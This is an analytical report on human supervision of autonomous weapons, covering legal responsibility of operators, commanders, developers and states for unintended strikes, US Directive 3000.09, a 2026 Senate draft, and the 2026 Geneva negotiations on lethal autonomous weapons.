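Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, calls the preference for keeping a human on the loop "more than a normative one". The preference also makes good military sense, because a link to the munition lets an operator send it to a better target, call it back if friendly troops move into the area, and see what it has hit. Without a link, the army may waste the munition or attack its own side.

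American experience gives this some support. Deveraux describes the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small weapon from the 1990s that searched for its own targets. It passed its tests, but according to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended strikes was too high, especially with larger search areas and longer flights. Commanders were also reluctant to use expensive munitions on a search that might find nothing. The risk of unintended strikes remains, though cheap drones have made expense less of a concern.

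The case for independence is strongest for targets such as air-defence radars. Deveraux points out that these are hard to find and may be deep in enemy territory, so munitions have to loiter for a long time where communications are poor. An army also has too few people and surveillance aircraft to watch every place where a radar might be. If the munitions aborted their missions whenever they lost contact, the enemy could protect its radars with jammers. Radio signals can also reveal where a drone or its crew is. Like Wood, Deveraux thinks the people who set such a weapon's limits remain in control of it.

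Militaries can sometimes overcome jamming without a weapon that chooses its own targets. In Ukraine, according to Meduza, machine vision has been widely used only for the last part of an attack, after an operator has picked the target. The software locks on and guides the drone even if the link then fails. Both armies also fly drones on fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag or break. With a lock-on system, the operator may lose the power to stop the strike in its final seconds, but a person has at least looked at the particular object being attacked. With a cable, the operator can usually see the object and stop the strike until the end.

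Neither method works for a radar that nobody has found yet. For that target, an army has a serious argument for sending munitions that work alone, within a small area and for a short time, where it has good reason to expect no civilians. That argument does not apply to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because a petrol station stays in one place. The crew could have chosen a particular tank from surveillance images before launch and used the software only to reach it. The machine would then not have chosen the target, but there would still have been nobody able to call off the attack after seeing people nearby.

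## Who is responsible when an operator does not intervene?

No court could convict an operator of failing to stop a drone that had no antenna to receive a stop command. Responsibility is harder to assign when a warning appeared on the screen, the operator had a working stop button but did not use it, and civilians died.

### The operator, the commander, the developer and the state

International law can hold a state responsible for breaking its obligations and individuals responsible for war crimes. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that only serious violations of IHL are war crimes. A state may therefore be responsible for a strike even if no court could convict anyone.

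| Who | What they could know | What they could control | Form of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising operator | Warnings and video during the flight | Whether to stop the weapon | Criminal, if failing to act can be a crime; otherwise military discipline |
| Commander | Test results, known faults, what the area probably contains | Whether, where and for how long to use the weapon | Criminal, for their own orders or for crimes by subordinates |
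| Developer | What the software learned from and where it fails | The target software, alarms and display | Criminal, for helping someone commit a war crime |
| State | What its forces, testers and lawyers report | Purchase, legal review, training and rules of use | State responsibility for breaches of IHL |

Developers are the hardest to prosecute. To convict a developer of assisting a war crime, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer knew the work would assist it. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, also requires that the developer acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who hides a fault to win a contract is acting for a different purpose.

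The state is responsible for what its forces do and fail to do, and for the conduct of private developers who work under its instructions, direction or control. If a company develops the weapon independently, the state may still be responsible for failing to review it properly. However, Bo and colleagues note that it is unsettled when an unintended strike breaches IHL and when it is only an accident.

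### One dismissed warning

Suppose one of the eight loitering munitions matches a lorry to its target profile and begins a 20-second dive. The operator sees a warning that the match is weak, realises that the lorry may be civilian, decides to take the risk and does nothing. The lorry is carrying refugees, and the strike kills four of them.

A prosecutor would first have to show that doing nothing can be a war crime. The treaties describe acts, such as launching or directing an attack. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) points out that the treaties do not make a failure to take precautions a crime in itself. Most national legal systems treat failing to prevent harm like causing it if the person had a legal duty to act. Additional Protocol I also requires states to repress grave breaches, the most serious violations, that result from such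 a failure. The Rome Statute has no general rule of this kind because its drafters dropped a proposed one, and scholars disagree about what that omission means.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack requires the operator to act. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Bo describes such a person as a "guarantor", someone who must prevent a danger they control from harming others, like the owner of a dangerous dog. A defence lawyer could reply that watching an attack is different from carrying it out. Orders naming the operator as the person who must stop the weapon would greatly weaken that defence.

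The operator must also have been able to prevent the deaths. On the earlier figures, stopping the dive takes 17 of the 20 seconds, so there was just enough time. One advantage of prosecuting the failure to stop the dive is that the court doesn't have to work out why the software chose the lorry, though it does have to ask whether an order would have saved the refugees.

The operator's state of mind is the largest obstacle to holding them responsible. People act with intent if they mean to cause the harm or are practically certain that it will happen. They are reckless if they see a risk and take it without justification, and negligent if they miss a risk that a careful person would have noticed. The operator in this case was at most reckless.

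Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to have acted "wilfully", which the ICRC and international tribunals take to include recklessness but not negligence. The Rome Statute requires intent, and many scholars think this excludes recklessness. Lawyers still dispute whether the Statute covers someone who foresees the deaths and accepts them.

Even on the earlier warning system's strict setting, only 38% of alerts were correct, far below practical certainty. A warning can therefore help prove that the operator saw a risk, but hardly ever that the operator knew civilians would die. A court that applied the Protocol might convict this operator, but the International Criminal Court probably could not.

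The likely charge also depends on how the victims died. If the lorry had been military and the refugees had been standing beside it, the likely charge would be a disproportionate attack. For that charge, both treaties require knowledge that the civilian harm would be excessive, so recklessness would not be enough. The attack on the lorry full of refugees is closest to an indiscriminate attack. Bo notes that neither treaty defines a separate war crime for attacks that are indiscriminate because they fail to distinguish civilians from military targets. International courts have instead prosecuted indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, even though hitting civilians through carelessness is different from aiming at them.

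### How the facts change the result

Suppose the operator has already had fifty alerts that day, all of them false. If 8.3% of alerts were normally correct, as on the sensitive setting, fifty false alerts in a row would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time, so the operator would have good reason to think the alarm was broken. An operator who sincerely believes that the next alert is also false has not knowingly taken a risk, and so is not reckless. Ignoring the alert without glancing at the video may still be negligent, which some countries punish as a crime and others through military discipline. Bo and colleagues warn that automation bias and confusing displays can keep users from noticing risks, so even negligence may be hard to prove.

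After fifty false alarms, the operator still has the same duty to act on the next alert, since it may be real. But a commander who hears about the false alarms and keeps the munitions flying knows that the operator can no longer rely on the alarm.

If the warning appears three seconds before impact, the operator cannot stop the munition in time and so is not criminally liable for failing to stop it. *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) treats the ability to supervise, intervene and stop the attack as a precondition of liability for failing to act in at least some situations. The operator could still be at fault for ignoring an earlier sign, such as refugees on the road two minutes before the munition dived.

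The prosecutor may then turn to the commander, who activated the weapon. Activation is an act, so they do not have to prove that an omission can be a war crime. If the commander knew that warnings would come too late and that refugees were using the road, the decision to launch may have been reckless.

If the commander switched off the alarm, the operator received no alert. Unless the video showed the refugees, the operator did not know about the risk, and nothing made it apparent that the attack had to stop.

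A commander's reasons for switching off an alarm matter. Doing so after fifty false alerts may be sensible if a second operator watches the video instead. But if the commander does it because alerts keep interrupting strikes, and puts nothing in the alarm's place, a court could treat that as evidence that the commander saw the risk and accepted it, though it would still not prove practical certainty.

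### Command responsibility when the subordinate is a machine

Commanders can be guilty of a war crime they neither ordered nor committed. Under command responsibility, they are liable if they had effective control over the subordinates who committed it, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The Protocol covers superiors who "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a crime was coming. This standard is much easier to meet than intent. If an operator dismisses every alert and the commander never reads the reports about it, the commander could be liable for the operator's next crime.

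The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, thinks this standard would be hard to apply to autonomous machines. Some lawyers would treat the weapon itself as the subordinate. Others reply that a subordinate must commit a crime, which requires a guilty mind, and that a commander cannot punish a machine. The second view fits the law better, because the Rome Statute applies only to people. States have also agreed in Geneva that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

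On that view, command responsibility depends on whether the human operator committed a crime. In the three-second case and the disabled-warning case, the operator probably did not, so the commander cannot be held responsible for a subordinate's crime. The prosecutor must instead prove that the commander personally committed a crime, and showing that the commander "should have known" is not enough. A commander who makes supervision impossible may therefore be harder to convict than one who gives a reckless operator good equipment.

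### Miller's model for human control

In *Command Responsibility*, US Army lawyer Matthew Miller uses that doctrine as a test for designing weapons. He defines meaningful human control as the control commanders need to do their duty. They must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, explain this to their forces, limit at least the time and place of its use, and investigate the causes of unexpected actions.

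This avoids much of the problem of the missing subordinate, because it focuses on what commanders do themselves and gives them specific tasks. Before launching the eight munitions, the commander would have to know how often they mistake civilian lorries for military ones and, by the same logic, how often the alarm is wrong. If the mistakes were too frequent for a road near a town, the commander would have to keep the munitions away from it or add supervision.

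Miller argues that a weapon's unintended action is unforeseeable only the first time. If the attack on the refugees' lorry was the first such mistake, the commander may have done nothing unlawful. But a commander who neither investigates nor reports it, and keeps using the munitions in the same way, could be criminally liable for the next deaths.

This works well for a repeated fault but less well for software that fails in new ways. A munition might attack a lorry in fog this week and a combine harvester in snow next month. Investigators can decide whether these are the same error only if they can find out why the software chose each target. Miller accepts this and expects that commanders may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it if its software can't be understood. Shared software is also a problem, because all eight munitions could make the "first" mistake before anyone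 has time to investigate.

Miller may also expect too much from criminal law. Knowing that a weapon has made a mistake is different from being practically certain that it will repeat it. His model is more convincing as a standard for design, training and investigation than as a way to close the gap in command responsibility.

### When the supervisor takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects the system's reputation instead of the operator. Operators are most at risk of taking the blame this way if an army gives them a stop button mainly so that it can call the weapon supervised.

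Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators faced several alarms at once and had no direct display of the cooling water level. They thought there was too much water and shut off pumps they needed. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

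In 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore after its crew became confused about which station controlled the steering. Ten sailors died. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), the Navy charged the captain with homicide and a petty officer with dereliction of duty. American safety investigators found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody responsible for the technology is known to have faced consequences.

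People on duty made mistakes in both accidents, and neither involved an autonomous weapon, but the cases show how easily the last person to touch the controls can be blamed. Criminal law gives a supervising operator some protection, since a court should not convict someone who had only three seconds to intervene. It may not protect the operator from a reprimand, a ruined career or a hostile news story. Bo proposes a treaty that requires human control, gives named people the duty to stop unlawful attacks, and ensures that they can.

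### What records can show

Good records can show whether people other than the operator are responsible. DiNapoli imagines a drone sent to attack a man in a blue hat that kills a civilian instead. If many men in the area wore blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff who chose the description are mainly at fault. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the designers and testers may be responsible. If it could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, those who trained its users may be at fault.

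Investigators of the strike on the refugees' lorry would need to know when the alert appeared, what the screen showed, what the operator did and when the munition hit. The times would clear the operator in the three-second case. A record of all earlier alerts would show the fifty false alarms, and a log of settings changes would show who disabled the warning. Bo and colleagues agree that digital logs could help investigators, although a log may show that the software chose the lorry but not why.

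Logs could also make the crumple zone worse, because they record precisely what the operator did ("Alert dismissed at 14:03"), while the decision to accept a high false-alarm rate may be in a test report from years earlier. Investigators need both records, but states have wide discretion over how they investigate and rarely share details, so an army could publish the operator's log and keep the test report secret.

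### Whether warnings create more liability

Warnings can widen liability because they give people reason to know about a risk. An operator who dismisses an alert can no longer say that nothing seemed wrong. If the alerts also go to headquarters, a commander may have the information that command responsibility requires.

Recklessness requires someone to have actually seen the risk, so ignorance can protect an individual from a criminal charge. A cynical commander might therefore prefer a weapon without alarms. Ignorance offers less protection against other forms of responsibility. Command responsibility covers what a commander should have known, and a state that leaves out a feasible alarm may have failed to take a precaution. Deliberately removing an alarm can also be evidence that someone foresaw the harm.

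Warnings can also protect operators who use them properly. After a tragedy, an alert that the operator wrongly dismissed looks obvious, so investigators should compare it with all the false alarms that looked the same at the time. Written orders on how to respond to alerts would help too, because an operator who followed them and still failed to stop an attack on refugees would have good evidence of having taken care.

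## What governments require of human supervision

Governments give little help to commanders who want to write such orders. The Pentagon has one of the most detailed public policies on autonomous weapons, Congress is considering a law, and states have discussed an international text in Geneva for more than ten years. All three leave the details of supervision to the armed forces.

### Judgment and supervision in the American directive

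U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human ...". A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that an operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions.

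This last category is the closest to a human on the loop, but its definition depends on the amount of damage, not on whether each strike is lawful. If one of the eight loitering munitions hit a lorry full of refugees and the operator then stopped the other seven, the Pentagon could argue that the weapon had met the definition. The wording suits runaway failure better than a single unlawful strike, for which the directive relies on the general duty to follow the law of war.

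"Appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a person on the loop. Operator-supervised weapons are only one kind of autonomous weapon, and the directive allows senior officials to approve others. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that the standard does not require constant control. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the standard was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how forces use the weapon. A commander can therefore exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, even with no way to stop the attack afterwards.

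According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, since it defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further intervention. The official may have been describing what American forces do in practice. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that they have deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. Just Security also interprets the directive as not currently authorising one, though the directive allows such weapons to be approved.

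Three senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development starts, and three have to approve them again before forces receive them. The directive exempts some weapons from this review:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they select only objects as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction
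- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming

Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt if they have no autonomous mode, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. A ship's close-in gun with an operator would normally qualify for an exemption. The eight loitering munitions would not, even with an operator watching them, because they search for targets instead of defending something. Under American policy, then, supervision exempts a weapon from the review only if the weapon is defensive and its targets are objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a similar exception for a treaty.

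The directive also requires the display to be easy for trained operators to understand, to show the state of the system, and to come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display that meets these requirements would show the operator that a munition's sensor had failed, but it might not show a line of civilian cars entering the search area.

A weapon's category can also become unclear during an attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. An operator selected the formation, so the swarm began as a semi-autonomous weapon. If it then searches for individual tanks, it is arguably selecting its own targets, and the directive doesn't make clear whether it may do so. An operator on the loop could pause the swarm and decide what it should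 do next, but the directive doesn't require anyone to watch a semi-autonomous weapon after launch.

### The revision that was due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive. There was no public sign of a new version by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it, but the 2023 text is the latest public version.

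The Pentagon has been more open about its plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with dates for nominating a commander, creating careers in robotics and consulting Congress. The command should start work by October 2027. None of the deadlines the article lists concerns the rules for supervising weapons.

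Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared that the Pentagon would move too fast and take people out of decisions to kill. Michael Horowitz, the former official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But reliability is only part of the problem, because correctly identifying a lorry doesn't show who is inside.

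Just Security wants the Pentagon to clarify how narrow a "specific target group" has to be, because the definition affects which weapons need supervision. If "any armoured vehicle in this valley" counted as a specific group, the Pentagon could class a weapon that searches the valley as semi-autonomous, and the weapon would then need neither senior review nor an operator who can stop it.

### The Senate committee's draft law

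The Senate Armed Services Committee would write more of this into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds that the weapons it covers must:

- allow human operators to supervise them
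- include a way to intervene or terminate
- have fail-safes that enable manual control
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

This goes well beyond the directive, which defines supervised weapons but does not require every autonomous weapon to be one. But a weapon that allows supervision may still go unsupervised. An army could buy munitions with a stop button and video feed, assign one operator to fifty of them, and apparently still comply. The draft also does not say what monitoring data would be "adequate". For the eight munitions, it could mean a live picture of the road or just a dot on a map.

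The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record could help fill the gap in data on how often warnings are right, because a near miss shows what the operator could see just before something almost went wrong. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

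The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is shorter. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more of the decisions to the Pentagon.

Neither version was law when Liang wrote in the summer, and Liang called the Senate provisions' prospects uncertain. The Senate's text would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and the memo of 30 November still included plans in case Congress did not legislate for the command. This is indirect evidence that the text had not become law by then. Congress could still pass the rules on supervision, with or without the command.

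### What the Geneva text requires

The GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, worked from a draft that its chair kept revising. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but never uses the word "supervision". It lists measures that states "should" take, such as limiting the area, duration and number of engagements, and preventing a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. It also recommends understandable displays, training, and steps against automation bias.

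Under one of these measures, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" means that a weapon could meet this measure even if nobody can deactivate it. Even the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia could have met it with a self-destruct timer.

The group met for the last time under that mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records a long argument about changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old order might suggest that people must control the weapon continuously while it operates. Pakistan objected that "control" alone might include a machine controlling itself. Finland then gave an example, arguing that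 a weapon's software can abort an attack after a person no longer can.

Ireland's proposal came closest to requiring a human on the loop. It would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway wanted similar wording to Ireland's but denied that it would require constant control. It argued that if the law requires a judgment at a particular moment, someone must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment.

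Norway's reading would demand more than it seems to. If the duty to cancel an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC thinks, someone must be able to stop the weapon for as long as it is active, even if they never touch the controls, which in effect requires a human on the loop. Singapore's objection is convincing for a ship's gun but much weaker for a munition that searches for two hours, so an exception for fast defensive weapons would have addressed most of it.

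Pakistan explained that if the text requires only care, a commander who plans diligently has complied, regardless of what the weapon can do afterwards, but if it requires a capacity to act, the weapon needs a working means of control.

The weaker wording seems to have prevailed. On the last day Türkiye, which rejects any requirement of constant control, still referred to "control and human judgment" in the text. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), from a South Korean news magazine, reports that wording on human control and protection was gone by the end. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep the September draft's provisions that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission and that someone can deactivate or neutralise it. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations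 Growing* (2026) concludes that the report does not reflect all the progress made but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Where the main states stand

The United States agrees that people should exercise judgment, but wants to let them do so before launch. Pakistan's delegate recalled an American proposal under which people would act on their judgment through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before the weapon is used. That proposal matches Directive 3000.09. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty.

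China's position is less clear. Its 2018 position paper for the group listed five features of the weapons it wanted to restrict, one of which was that nobody can terminate them once they have started. Almost any weapon with a stop control would fall outside that description. In September 2026 China called human control a "core element" but wanted the text to say that this control need not be constant. It also asked to delete the limits on duration and area, and proposed that developers add deactivation and self-destruction capabilities only "as needed". China pointed out that some small weapons already deactivate themselves when they lose contact, which supports letting developers choose the mechanism but not letting them omit it.

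Russia has accepted in earlier working papers that people should be able to intervene and deactivate these weapons, but it insists that each state may choose its own methods of control. At the November conference it argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons. JURIST also reports that Russia cited its 2024 paper, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's main disagreement with the treaty's supporters is therefore over binding international rules rather than the usefulness of a stop control.

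Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in November, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted more than 70 that accepted the CCW expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations.

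Not all governments want the same rules on human supervision. Bangladesh warned that "indirect" control could become remote or merely procedural, and Nigeria did not want it to permit token human involvement. Both wanted firmer wording than the chair had offered. Denmark found Ireland's proposal promising but was also ready to accept the chair's version. A binding treaty could therefore say little about what an operator must be able to do.

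### What the review conference decided

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and was due to end on 20 November, but it ran into Saturday morning. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. States will decide later whether the instrument will be binding.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning, it would have had delegates "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks the United States and Russia got what they wanted, because either can veto binding rules later. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant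 step forward.

The new mandate is a small step beyond the previous one, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to a report published by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The group can now write the instrument itself. But the new mandate includes no decision on human supervision, and one determined state can keep any supervision requirement out of the text.

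### Four questions for each text

The table compares existing American policy with the main proposals. The last two rows cover only the wording that Ireland and China put forward in September.

| Text | Must someone supervise? | What must they be able to see? | How quickly must they be able to intervene? | What if they cannot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No, though some supervised defensive weapons skip senior review | The state of the system, on a clear display | Before "unacceptable" damage, but only for supervised weapons | A weapon that cannot keep to its limits must end the engagement or get operator input |
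| Senate committee draft (2026) | The weapon must allow it | "Adequate" monitoring data | No time given | Fail-safes must enable manual control |
| Rolling text (December 2025) | No | Nothing specific, but the display should be understandable | In a "timely manner", unless the weapon can shut itself down | Self-destruction or self-deactivation is enough |
| Irish wording (2026) | Not constantly, but people must be able to act on their judgment | Nothing specific | At any point in the weapon's operation | Not specified |
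| Chinese wording (2026) | No constant control | Nothing specific | No time given | Deactivation or self-destruction "as needed" |

None of these texts names a proxy indicator that should make an operator pause a weapon. They also don't set a maximum rate of false alarms, how many seconds an operator should have to intervene, or how many weapons one operator may supervise. The ICRC told the September session that the proposed measures contain no specific thresholds, not even a maximum area or duration.

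A good reason to keep most of these numbers out of a treaty is that weapons differ in how much intervention time they can allow. A time that suits a munition on a two-hour search would make a ship's gun unusable, and one that suits the gun would be useless for the munition. But words such as "timely" and "adequate" are hard to enforce. If the operator needs 17 seconds to stop a dive and the munition reaches the lorry in 15, the army can still say it designed the control to be timely. A rule could avoid this without fixing a number for every weapon by requiring each state to measure how long its operators take to intervene and to show that the weapon gives them that long.

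The December 2025 version of the draft included such a limit. It recommended restricting the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself, but didn't set the number. Norway described how this could work, with the weapon needing fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes. If the commander of the eight munitions set the limit at two, a software fault could cause at most two wrong strikes before someone had to look at what the munitions had hit. The chair's later version dropped the explicit reference to a limit. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked to restore it, while Denmark welcomed the deletion.
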